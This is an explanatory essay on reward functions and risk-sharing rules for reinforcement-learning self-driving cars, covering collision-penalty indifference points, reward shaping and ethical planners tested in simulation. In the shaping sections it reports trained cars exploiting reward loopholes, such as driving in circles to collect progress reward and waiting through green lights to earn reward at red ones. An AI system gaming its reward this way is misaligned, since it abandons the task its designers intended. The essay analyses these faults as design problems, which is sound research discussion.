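Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 unit per kilometre, a collision subtracts 100, and staying parked scores zero. Arriving safely then scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100, or −95. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p is 95 ÷ 105, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 safe trips for every crash. The safe trips cover 95 km and the crashed one covers 5 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 100 km.

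It is no accident that the answer equals the penalty. A car that drives D kilometres per crash earns r × D, where r is the reward per kilometre, and loses the penalty K. It does as well as a parked car when the two are equal:

kilometres per crash = K ÷ r

The length of the trip cancels out, so when a kilometre earns 1 unit and parking scores zero, the collision penalty equals the number of kilometres per crash at the indifference point. Penalties for delay raise the crash rate at that point. If failing to set out carries a penalty of 10 units in the same example, the indifference point becomes one crash per 47.5 km, although the collision penalty is still 100.

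One of the two functions that had passed was for crossing intersections. It gave 1 unit for arriving and subtracted 10 for a crash, which put its indifference point at one crash per 0.11 km. The stricter one, from a system called LeTS-Drive, subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash, where v is the speed in metres per second. Despite this large penalty, its indifference point was still only about one crash per kilometre, because the trips were only 40 metres long and running out of time was also heavily penalised.

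Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States. Their lowest benchmark was a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Under the LeTS-Drive function, driving would score higher than parking even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. This implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. Since Knox and colleagues assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, a sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 km per crash. In the 10 km example, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to 2,000 to match the drunk teenager's crash rate, and to 75,000 to match the sober driver's.

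The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator can register every scrape. A designer who penalizes every contact might reasonably set a smaller penalty for the mildest ones, but unreported scrapes can hardly explain a 2,000-fold difference.

A trained car can crash much less often than the indifference point of its reward function. At 36 km/h, the Tartu function gives about 5 units per kilometre for waypoints and subtracts 2 for a collision, so its indifference point is about one crash per 0.4 km. Sisask and colleagues modelled this function on Gigaflow's, yet the cars that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained with Gigaflow drove for years in simulation between incidents. Most collisions can be avoided with little loss of reward, so even a small penalty can teach a car to avoid them.

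The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress. With a penalty of 100, a car would set out in a blizzard even if it would crash once every 150 km on average, because 150 units of progress outweigh one crash. The penalty also matters on ordinary streets. Suppose that slowing down beside parked vans means the car covers 10 metres less before its time runs out, a loss of 0.01 units. Ignoring any reward lost after a crash, slowing down is worthwhile with a penalty of 100 only if it cuts the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. With a penalty of 75,000, any cut above 1 in 7.5 million is enough.

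### Reward shaping and the other checks

Comparing preferences and calculating the indifference point are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. A function that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four may have one.

| Check | Example in driving |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. |
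| 2. Preferences that contradict people's | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. |
| 3. Wrong tolerance for risk | The indifference point is one crash per kilometre. |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The car drives in circles, collecting reward for progress, and never arrives. |
| 5. Missing attributes | The function omits passengers' experience, so the car accelerates and brakes violently. |
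| 6. Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same damage to the car. |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the weights until one learning algorithm drives acceptably. |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper leaves out the discount factor or the rule for ending a drive. |

Reward shaping gives extra reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will help learning, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Designers are tempted to use it because an untrained car almost never reaches the destination by chance, so a reward for arriving teaches it very little at first. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. With shaping, however, the behaviour with the highest score may no longer be the best driving. The racing paper rewarded its car for staying near the centre of the track and reports that the car therefore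 missed the best line.

Any term in a reward function can conflict with safety. A penalty for using fuel, for example, discourages the car from accelerating, even to escape a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that fuel is a real cost, and that with correct weights its penalty would be negligible compared with the penalty for a crash. Staying in the centre of a lane, however, has no value in itself, so any safety or progress the car gives up for it is wasted.

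There is a safe way to shape rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can give every state a number Φ (phi) for how promising it is, and pay the car only for changes in that number:

shaping reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

If Φ measures closeness to the destination, a car driving in a circle gains reward as it approaches the destination and loses reward as it moves away. Over a whole drive these gains and losses cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting point, so this kind of shaping can speed up learning without changing which driving policy is best. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that the best policy would stay the same.

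Shaping can also create loopholes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found one in the reward function of Roach, a popular RL driving system. The function rewarded the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to wait through the green and collect the easy reward at the next red. Many later unlearned this, but still approached green lights unusually slowly.

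The most important check on a collision penalty may be whether it was chosen by trial and error. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. A penalty chosen this way depends on the learning algorithm and how long it trained, as well as on how bad the designers think a crash is. It may also work badly on roads where the designers never tried it. Knox and colleagues accept some tinkering, for example when designers watch the car and realise they left out something they care about.

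### Whether a realistic penalty would stop the car from driving

A penalty like 75,000 could prevent a car from learning to drive well. An untrained car might crash every kilometre, and would then lose 74,999 units per kilometre by driving and nothing by staying parked, so it would quickly learn not to move. Jaeger and colleagues keep their collision penalty at 1 unit, against 100 for completing a route, because a large penalty would punish the car for starting to drive early in training.

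Many researchers also push the car to keep moving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used CARLA and lists eleven that end the run if the car stands still for too long. Other researchers penalise standing still, which can make crashing the better option for the car. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. If every step of waiting carries a small penalty, a long enough wait is penalised more than driving into the obstacle. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) sets a collision penalty of 500, but it also penalises the car at every step for deviating from 5 metres per second. The total penalty for a hundred steps at a standstill is therefore at least as large as the penalty for a crash.

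Knox and colleagues offer two ways round the objection. One is to start with a driving policy that is already competent. If it crashes once every 100,000 km, it gains 25,000 units over that distance even with a penalty of 75,000, so driving scores higher than parking from the start. This has become more practical since they wrote, because developers such as Nvidia and PlusAI now train by imitation before they use RL. Human data can also help a weak learner during RL. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars by self-play on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the collision rate in tests from about 34% to about 23%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a penalty of 75,000.

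The other way is to raise the penalty in stages, always keeping it below the number of kilometres the car currently drives per crash. A car that crashes every 10 km could train with a penalty of 5, and one that crashes every 1,000 km with a penalty of several hundred. The low early penalties are a temporary form of shaping and do no lasting harm, provided that training continues up to the final, realistic penalty.

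Both replies are plausible, but Knox and colleagues left it to later research to show that they work. One likely difficulty is that a good driver crashes too rarely to learn much from it, while a single loss of 75,000 units outweighs everything else in the training data. Simulators help because engineers can start many drives in dangerous situations. Constrained RL would avoid the huge penalty by limiting risk separately. Either way, the objection concerns how to train the car and is no reason to think that a crash is worth only a kilometre of progress. A designer who uses a small penalty for convenience should say so and record the figure they consider right.

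### Reward functions since the review

The faults have persisted since the review. Abouelazm and colleagues found many reward functions that give every collision the same penalty, however severe. Most of the functions they reviewed simply added their terms together, several left out comfort, and none considered fuel or other running costs. The only method they found for validating a reward function was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to carry out by hand for a task as complex as driving.

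Shaping also remains common. In the survey by Delavari and colleagues, the most frequent reward terms included speed, distance from the lane centre and collision penalties. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses both speed and lane-centre terms, and its speed reward rises up to 80 km/h.

Collision penalties are also still small. In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the penalty was 20 units or half the reward earned so far, whichever was smaller. A crash could never cancel all the reward the car had earned, so parking would not have been the better option at any crash rate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 unit for reaching the goal. With the stricter of its two fixed settings, a collision at 36 km/h subtracts 4 units, so about four safe arrivals offset one crash. With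 the simpler setting, one and a half arrivals are enough.

The simpler setting also shows the effect of leaving an attribute, in this case comfort, out of the reward. It rewards only reaching the goal and avoiding collisions and the road edge. In ordinary simulated traffic, a car trained this way scored about 26 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 94 for a basic rule-based driver. Comfort rose to about 39 when the researchers added a rule-based planner and a separate program that compared several of the car's preferred actions and took comfort into account.

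CaRL made more progress on shaping. Its function rewards only completing the route, reduces that reward for lesser faults such as speeding, and ends the drive after a collision. With the usual amount of experience in each training update, it scored 21 on a standard measure of driving, compared with 34 for Roach's shaped function. With four times as much, it scored 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because many of the Roach cars had learned not to drive. Training on 300 million steps of experience raised CaRL's score to 64. Shaping may therefore be less necessary than researchers once thought, at least for those with enough computing power.

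The crash penalty in CaRL is still odd. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1, or 49, far more than one that stays parked. Once moving, the car has a strong incentive to avoid a collision because it would lose the reward for the rest of the route, but that incentive weakens as the trip goes on. Ignoring discounting, a crash reduces the total reward by 96 units when 5% of the route is complete and by only 6 when 95% is complete. A pedestrian near the destination is as vulnerable as one near the start, so a designer who relies on lost future reward to deter crashes should check for this effect.

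Some researchers now automate the trial and error. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to write shaped reward functions, and judges them by the trained car's success rate, meaning how often it completes its task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes AutoReward, in which a language model rewrites the function in response to training results. This saves labour, but success rate is a crude measure of safety. If a crash and a late arrival count equally as failures, nothing in the search favours a reward function that distinguishes between them.

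The Tartu function and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* improve on this by penalising collisions more heavily at higher speeds. Both papers also publish their coefficients, which lets outsiders calculate these figures. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real driving and proposes one that accounts for risk. These are research systems, and a low collision penalty in a simulator hurts nobody, but it would matter if the same numbers were still in use when a car reached the road.

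### Money as the unit of reward

Even a careful designer setting the collision penalty has no obvious way to add up injuries, travel time and jolts. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. The reward would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects, including people outside the car, and things that nobody buys directly would be assigned prices. The designer would then have no weights to tune, and other people could dispute each price separately.

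Governments already put a price on the risk of death. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

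This answers the problem of the parked vans, where driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 added 1.8 seconds per 100 metres. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an invented figure), the delay costs one cent. At $11.6 million per death, slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of killing someone by more than about 1 in 1.2 billion. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for slowing. A regulator could check each step of this reasoning, which is impossible with a penalty set by trial and error.

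Some outcomes, however, are hard to put a number on. Knox and colleagues would much rather use a car that cancels half its trips and completes the rest than one that always stops halfway, though both make the same progress on average. The harm of stopping short also depends on information the car doesn't have, such as whether the passenger is going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack. Breaking the law is even harder to quantify, because the consequences include fines, time in court and sometimes prison. A reward function that counted only the fine would favor speeding whenever the benefit outweighed the fine.

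The official value of a life, $11.6 million, is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, so it doesn't follow that anyone would accept that sum to be killed. It is therefore a better guide to how fast to pass a row of vans than to an unavoidable collision in which one person will probably die. Poor people also can't pay as much to reduce a risk, so a designer who used each person's own figure would set a smaller penalty for endangering them. Using one figure for everyone prevents this, but the designer would then be making a moral decision rather than measuring what people will pay.

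The figure also reflects what people will pay to reduce their own risk. In traffic, the passenger saves time while the pedestrian bears much of the danger, without agreeing to it or benefiting from it. A total in dollars doesn't show who bears the risk or how it is spread. At $11.6 million per death, a one-in-a-billion risk to each of a thousand pedestrians costs $11.60, and so does a one-in-a-million risk to a single cyclist. Many people would see a moral difference between the two, but a reward function that contained only the total would score them the same.

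## Choosing how risk is shared between people

A designer who keeps each person's risk separate, instead of adding the risks together, needs a risk-sharing rule for choosing between manoeuvres that put different people at different risk. Researchers have written several such rules as formulas and tested them in simulated traffic. Each person's risk is probability times harm, with harm usually measured from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury).

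### Six rules and three manoeuvres

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out unlawfully in front of a car with one occupant. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left towards a cyclist, or swerve into a barrier on the right. The barrier endangers the occupant most, but the car may still clip the pedestrian or rebound towards the cyclist. With illustrative figures, the risks are:

| Manoeuvre | Occupant | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Highest |
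|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Swerve left | 0.02 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Swerve to the barrier | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

One option is to minimise the total, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, where Rᵢ is the risk to person i. Under this rule, the car swerves left. The argument for it is utilitarian, in that each person's safety counts the same, so less total risk is better. But the total can be low even when one person bears most of the risk. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) compares giving one person a 50% chance of the worst harm (a risk of 0.5) with giving two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6 (a total risk of 0.6). Minimising the total puts all the risk on one person, although many people would rather share it. Defenders of the rule can answer that everyone is sometimes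 an occupant and sometimes a pedestrian, so the lowest total also gives each person the lowest risk over a lifetime. That is true only if people alternate between these roles. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car would bear the risk of the left swerves and get much less of the benefit.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that a society should accept inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off members. Applied to driving, this becomes a rule that minimises the largest individual risk, max Rᵢ. Under this rule, the car steers into the barrier, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.18. But because only the largest risk counts, the rule would allow ten other people's risks to rise from 0.01 to 0.17 in order to lower one person's from 0.19 to 0.18. A designer can prevent this by limiting how far anyone else's risk may rise, but then has to choose the limit.

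Equal treatment means minimising the average difference between people's risks, taken over every pair:

average difference = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ÷ number of pairs

This rule also leads to the barrier, with an average difference of 0.08, against 0.17 for the left swerve and 0.23 for braking. It discourages the car from concentrating risk on one person. Used alone, though, it would make the car harm people just to make their risks more equal. In Geisslinger's example, a car following it would choose certain and maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one. The usual solution is to combine it with a rule that counts total risk, so that a gain in equality has to outweigh the extra risk it creates.

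None of these rules considers that the pedestrian caused the danger. A responsibility rule does, by minimising

(1 − r₁)R₁ + (1 − r₂)R₂ + … + (1 − rₙ)Rₙ

where r is 0 for a blameless person and rises towards 1 with the seriousness of the fault. If r is 0.5 for the pedestrian, braking scores 0.02 + 0.17 = 0.19, while both swerves score 0.28, so the car brakes. Even a reduction of a quarter would be enough here. The rule acts on Kamm and Kauppinen's point that whoever caused the danger may fairly bear more of it, and it may also discourage people from stepping out in the knowledge that the car will stop.

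Critics can call this a punishment that a machine imposes without a hearing. Geisslinger answers that r always stays below 1, so the car never gains by endangering the pedestrian. The reduction only affects who bears a risk that somebody has to bear. This answers the charge of punishment better than it answers the objection that the car doesn't know why someone broke the rule. The car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker, and a small child who runs out breaks the same rule as a reckless adult.

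A cap instead excludes any manoeuvre that puts someone above a maximum risk. With a cap of 0.2, only the barrier is acceptable. With a cap of 0.3, both swerves are acceptable, and the car needs another rule to choose between them. With a cap of 0.1, nothing is acceptable, so the cap gives no protection in the kind of emergency where people might most want it. Its defenders can say that it is mainly for ordinary driving, where the car nearly always has a safe alternative. Speed limits already restrict risk in this way, without putting a number on the risk.

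Finally, a designer can give some people priority. If the occupant comes first, braking and swerving left tie with an occupant risk of 0.02, and the car needs a tie-breaker. If the pedestrian and the cyclist come first, the car steers into the barrier, which gives them a combined risk of 0.14. Li and Okhrin describe a planner with strict priority, which ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order.

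People may expect a car they own or hire to favor their safety, much as they expect a human driver to. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues instead that a person's exposure to risk should reflect vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. By all three criteria, a cyclist has a stronger claim to protection than the car's occupants. One could still defend giving occupants a limited priority, which ends when someone outside the car would be seriously injured.

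A simple reason to prioritise vulnerable road users is that pedestrians and cyclists pose very little danger to others. But this priority can have perverse effects. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss Goodall's example of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimises harm hits the one with the helmet, which gives riders a reason not to wear one. They suggest it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision. A designer should also check whether the estimate of harm already reflects a cyclist's lack of protection, because if it does, giving cyclists extra weight counts the same vulnerability twice.

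### How a car estimates harm

All these rules need an estimate of harm for a collision that has not happened. One of the fuller models is in a trajectory planner, a program that generates possible paths for the car and selects one (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*). It starts with the sudden change in velocity, Δv, that road user A would undergo in a collision with B:

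Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two parties' directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they come together, and the fraction makes the change in velocity larger for the lighter party. If a 1,600 kg car at 36 km/h (10 m/s) hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s.

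A second formula converts this into harm:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a serious injury, meaning one rated 3 or higher on a standard six-point scale, and it rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people outside. For vehicles, c_area depends on which part is hit. In the records, impacts on the driver's side did more harm than impacts on the passenger's side, but only because the passenger seat is often empty, so they gave both sides the same value.

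The model leaves out property damage and personal traits such as age. It also avoids the moral judgement of ranking death against lifelong disability, because it counts every injury above the threshold equally. But this means it gives the same weight to a collision that breaks a leg as to one that is likely to kill, if both have the same probability of serious injury.

The car lacks much of the information needed to estimate risk well. It usually has no information about how many people are in another vehicle or where they sit, so the planner calculates one risk per road user. A full bus can then count the same as a cyclist, even though the rule is meant to minimise total risk. The probability of collision is also uncertain. The planner models errors in predicting other people's movements, but not errors in detecting those people.

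Modest errors in estimating harm can change which manoeuvre the car chooses. In the three-manoeuvre example, suppose that collisions would hurt the cyclist 25% more than the car estimates. The true total risk is then 0.345 for the left swerve and 0.335 for the barrier, so a car trying to minimise total risk would hit the cyclist even though the barrier was the lower-risk choice. Overestimating harm to the occupant has a similar effect. A designer could test how sensitive the choice is to such errors by varying each estimate within its margin of error and recording how often the choice changes.

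### Three moral theories in a Markov decision process

de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, put three risk-sharing rules into an MDP. The car chose from 15 actions, combining three levels of acceleration with five steering movements. Most actions had an 80% chance of the intended result and a 10% chance of each neighbouring one. In normal driving, the car followed a reward function for progress, traffic law and distance from other people. A risk-sharing rule took over only when every available action led to a collision.

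They measured harm as the change in a road user's velocity multiplied by a constant for physical vulnerability. The utilitarian rule minimised total expected harm. The Rawlsian rule found the action with the most equal harms, then reduced the largest harm as far as possible without increasing anyone else's. The egalitarian rule multiplied each person's harm by its squared distance from the average harm and minimised the sum.

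In the simulation, two pedestrians walked into the road and the car moved into the opposite lane to avoid them. The researchers then placed an oncoming vehicle in its path. The car hit a pedestrian under all three rules, at about 11 km/h with the utilitarian rule, 14 km/h with the Rawlsian rule and 16 km/h with the egalitarian rule.

The egalitarian result shows a serious fault in that formula. One available action had expected harms of 0.39 for the car's occupants, 4.69 for the first pedestrian, 0.74 for the other vehicle and 0 for the second pedestrian. The car instead accelerated, with expected harms of 0.43, 4.91, 0.82 and 4.60. Everyone was worse off, and the total almost doubled, from 5.8 to 10.8. The formula still gave this action a better (lower) score, 46 against 50, because endangering the second pedestrian raised the average and brought the first pedestrian's harm closer to it.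 The standard objection to equality is that it can favour making everyone worse off, and multiplying harm by inequality did not prevent this. de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that the rule did worse than the other two here and suggest trying a measure other than variance.

The Rawlsian result depended on the estimate of vulnerability. At such low speeds, the published curves for the risk of death showed little difference between road users, so the group set the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone. A change in velocity therefore counted the same for a pedestrian as for a car occupant protected by a bumper and an airbag. If the constant for pedestrians had been 1.5, the rule would have favoured hitting the oncoming vehicle, at least among the six actions the paper lists.

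How far ahead the car could plan also mattered. In another run, with the oncoming vehicle starting 80 metres along the road, the car began to swerve, could not finish the manoeuvre and hit a wall. When it could plan one step further ahead, it avoided the crash, so no moral rule was needed. But the extra step increased the calculation time from 60 seconds to 802, which is far too long for a real car.

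### Claims of different strength

Evans and colleagues, including the same engineers, developed an alternative called Ethical Valence Theory. Under this theory, every road user has a claim to safety that the car should respect, and the claim is stronger if the collision would hurt that person more. A separate weight, the valence, represents how acceptable society finds it to protect a given kind of person. The designers choose a moral profile, which is used to settle conflicts between the people inside the car and those outside.

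The paper describes two profiles. A car with "risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence, unless its own occupants would be severely injured. A car with "threshold egoism" protects its occupants, unless someone with a higher valence would be severely injured. The threshold for a severe injury is the change in velocity that gives roughly a 10% chance of serious injury, which the paper sets at 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian, 7.8 m/s for people in a frontal collision and 5.6 m/s for an impact on the driver's side.

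In their example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a child on foot or a wall. The child has the highest valence and the car's occupants have the lowest. (Ranking people by age conflicts with official guidance in some countries, and Evans and colleagues use it only as an illustration.) The outcome depends on speed:

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the child |
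| 54 km/h | Hits the child | Hits the wall |

At 27 km/h, neither hitting the wall nor hitting the child reaches the severe limit, so each profile protects the side it favours. At 54 km/h, all the collisions are severe and both profiles switch sides. The altruistic car hits the child, causing an expected harm of 12.6, to spare its occupants the same expected harm at the wall. People who chose the altruistic setting to protect children might be dismayed that it does so only at low speed.

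The sharp limits also magnify errors. Near the limit for the wall, the altruistic car would hit the wall if it estimated a change in velocity of 7.7 m/s, but the child if it estimated 7.9 m/s. The vulnerability constant magnifies errors too. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − P), where P is the probability of serious injury, so it is 10 when P is 0.90 and 20 when P is 0.95. A small error at high speed can therefore double the calculated harm. Evans and colleagues call the constant imperfect and adopt it only for their example. They see the theory's use of valences as an advantage because the decision does not rest on harm estimates alone. But valences add a different uncertainty, since someone has to decide who deserves more weight.

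### Whether the car itself does any ethics

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that a car does not reason about right and wrong, even when people describe its choices in terms of claims and moral profiles. They say that a computer manipulates numbers without understanding what they refer to, and that a value such as dignity cannot be reduced to a calculation. They compare the car with a coffee machine that decides whom to serve. If it served young men but never old women, people would object to the discrimination, although the machine has no concept of age or sex. Its designers would have to restrict what it did, but would not need to give it the capacity for moral judgement.

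On this view, designers do the moral reasoning in advance. They decide which facts matter, such as whether someone is a passenger or a child, and write a procedure that uses them. A procedure inspired by utilitarian or Rawlsian theory doesn't make the car a utilitarian or a Rawlsian. None of the planners described here needs to reason morally, so one can accept this practical conclusion without settling whether a machine ever could. The view also means that designers can't excuse a choice by saying that the car made it. It doesn't establish which procedure is right, and Evans and colleagues consider choosing and justifying one harder than programming it.

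The 2023 version also uses the valences in ordinary driving. Previously, de Moura and colleagues had penalized every collision equally, regardless of who was hit, until a crash became unavoidable. The new reward function multiplies the penalties for collisions and for coming too close by a weight for each road user. A car approaching a cyclist with a strong claim would slow down or leave more room well before an emergency.

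For unavoidable collisions, Evans and colleagues add limits to their Rawlsian rule. The car must still obey traffic law, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, for example by driving onto the pavement. Among the actions that meet these limits, the rule minimises the largest expected harm, provided that everyone else stays below a danger threshold. Evans and colleagues note that the detailed crash data needed to set that threshold is not widely available. In the three-manoeuvre example, a strict reading of the limits excludes both swerves, because each puts the uninvolved cyclist at risk. The car would brake, as it would under Lawlor's rule against swerving towards others.

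### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, combines five of the rules. TUM (2023), the university where they developed it, presented it as the first ethical algorithm to distribute levels of risk instead of making either/or choices. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to each road user on each one. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, scores the rest and briefly follows the best one before repeating the process. If no path is acceptable, it chooses one based on risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort.

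The risk score, which the planner tries to keep low, is

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B ÷ n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ

J_B is the average risk to the n road users, J_E is the average difference between their risks, and J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone. The last term gives less weight to people responsible for the danger. Drivers of heavy vehicles get a small r whatever they do, because their vehicles bring danger to the road. The weights w determine how much each rule counts.

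J_B is an average, so each person's risk counts for less when there are more road users. A pedestrian's risk of 0.01 adds 0.005 to the average when there are two road users and 0.0005 when there are twenty. In ordinary driving, the planner adds the risk score to separate scores for progress and comfort, so the car would accept more danger to the same pedestrian, for the same saving of time, on a busier street. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by n to keep the balance between the rules the same in any traffic, but a designer could keep that balance without reducing the weight of risk relative to time.

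They tested the planner in about 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a baseline that ignored risk. In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm) and also tried each rule alone. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions, on a scale where one person's worst possible injury counts as 1. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

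| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Least total risk | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Least possible harm | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner caused 56% less harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish one, while harm to its own occupants rose by only 6%. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 34%, and they bore about two-thirds of the added harm. Geisslinger's description of the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car leaves this out. The numbers are also small. The total reduction in harm to vulnerable road users, 1.91, is equivalent to about two collisions with the worst possible injury. In the original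 test, which gave the rules equal weight, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car.

Minimising total risk alone protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the full combination did, and protected everyone else slightly better. The harm estimate already accounts for pedestrians being easier to injure, so even a rule that counts everyone's risk equally gives them considerable protection. Equal treatment protected vulnerable road users best, but it raised total harm by about a third.

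The rule for the worst-off did badly here because Geisslinger's version depends on how severe a collision would be but not on how likely it is. The car may then accept a likely collision to avoid a very unlikely one that would be slightly worse. Vulnerable road users suffered more under this rule than under the selfish planner. These results are weak evidence against Rawls's idea, because a rule that minimised the highest risk, as in the three-manoeuvre example, might do much better.

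Capping the maximum acceptable risk helped more than changing the mix of rules. A cap of 0.00001 reduced total harm for the combined planner from 15.21 to 12.00. In a separate demonstration, an even lower cap kept the car behind a slow scooter when it would otherwise have overtaken into heavy oncoming traffic. The car had to look two seconds ahead, because with only one second it could begin to overtake before detecting the danger.

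Tightening the cap from 0.00001 to 0.000001 raised total harm slightly, to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests this is probably because the simulated traffic follows fixed paths and never reacts, so another vehicle may run into a car that slows or stops for safety. Real drivers would usually brake. Because the simulated traffic never reacts, the self-driving car always had to be the one to avoid a collision, so the simulations could not test the responsibility rule.

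According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo argued in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. Conflict alone is not a decisive objection, since Geisslinger combines the principles precisely because each gives unacceptable results on its own. But in a weighted sum the weights settle every conflict, and the principles do not determine the weights. Such conflicts occur in the simulations. In some scenarios, the best paths under different principles were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds, although in most they were close.

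### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's own perspective. When a self-driving car passes through another driver's blind spot, its planned path may be exact, but the other driver doesn't know what it is. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore makes two estimates for each pair of road users: the risk to the self-driving car, given its uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the risk to the other road user, given that person's likely uncertainty about the car.

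The study compared three settings in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on a US motorway. The egoistic setting counts only risk to the car, the altruistic setting counts only risk to others, and the collective setting averages the two, which makes it a version of the least-total-risk rule. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

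The altruistic setting had the worst overall result. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. This is a reason not to leave occupants out of the calculation altogether, although a rule that includes them but gives other people more weight might avoid the problem.

The cars also drove differently. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass. At a merge, the collective car took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements and waited for a wider one when they could not. Considering other people did not always slow the car down.

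The weakest part of the method is its estimate of what other drivers expect. Good models of this do not yet exist, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand at low, medium and high levels. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other vehicles did not react to the car. The percentages also describe calculated risk, so they would mean fewer injuries only if the calculations are accurate.

These planners apply their risk-sharing formulas each time they choose a path. Li and Okhrin instead used a risk measure based on Geisslinger's as a cost during RL, so that the car would learn to limit risk to others.

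## Training the car to follow the chosen rule

With RL, engineers can build a risk-sharing rule into the driving policy during training. The car then slows for a cyclist, for example, because slowing scored well in many similar situations. Engineers have four main ways to build in the rule and can combine them.

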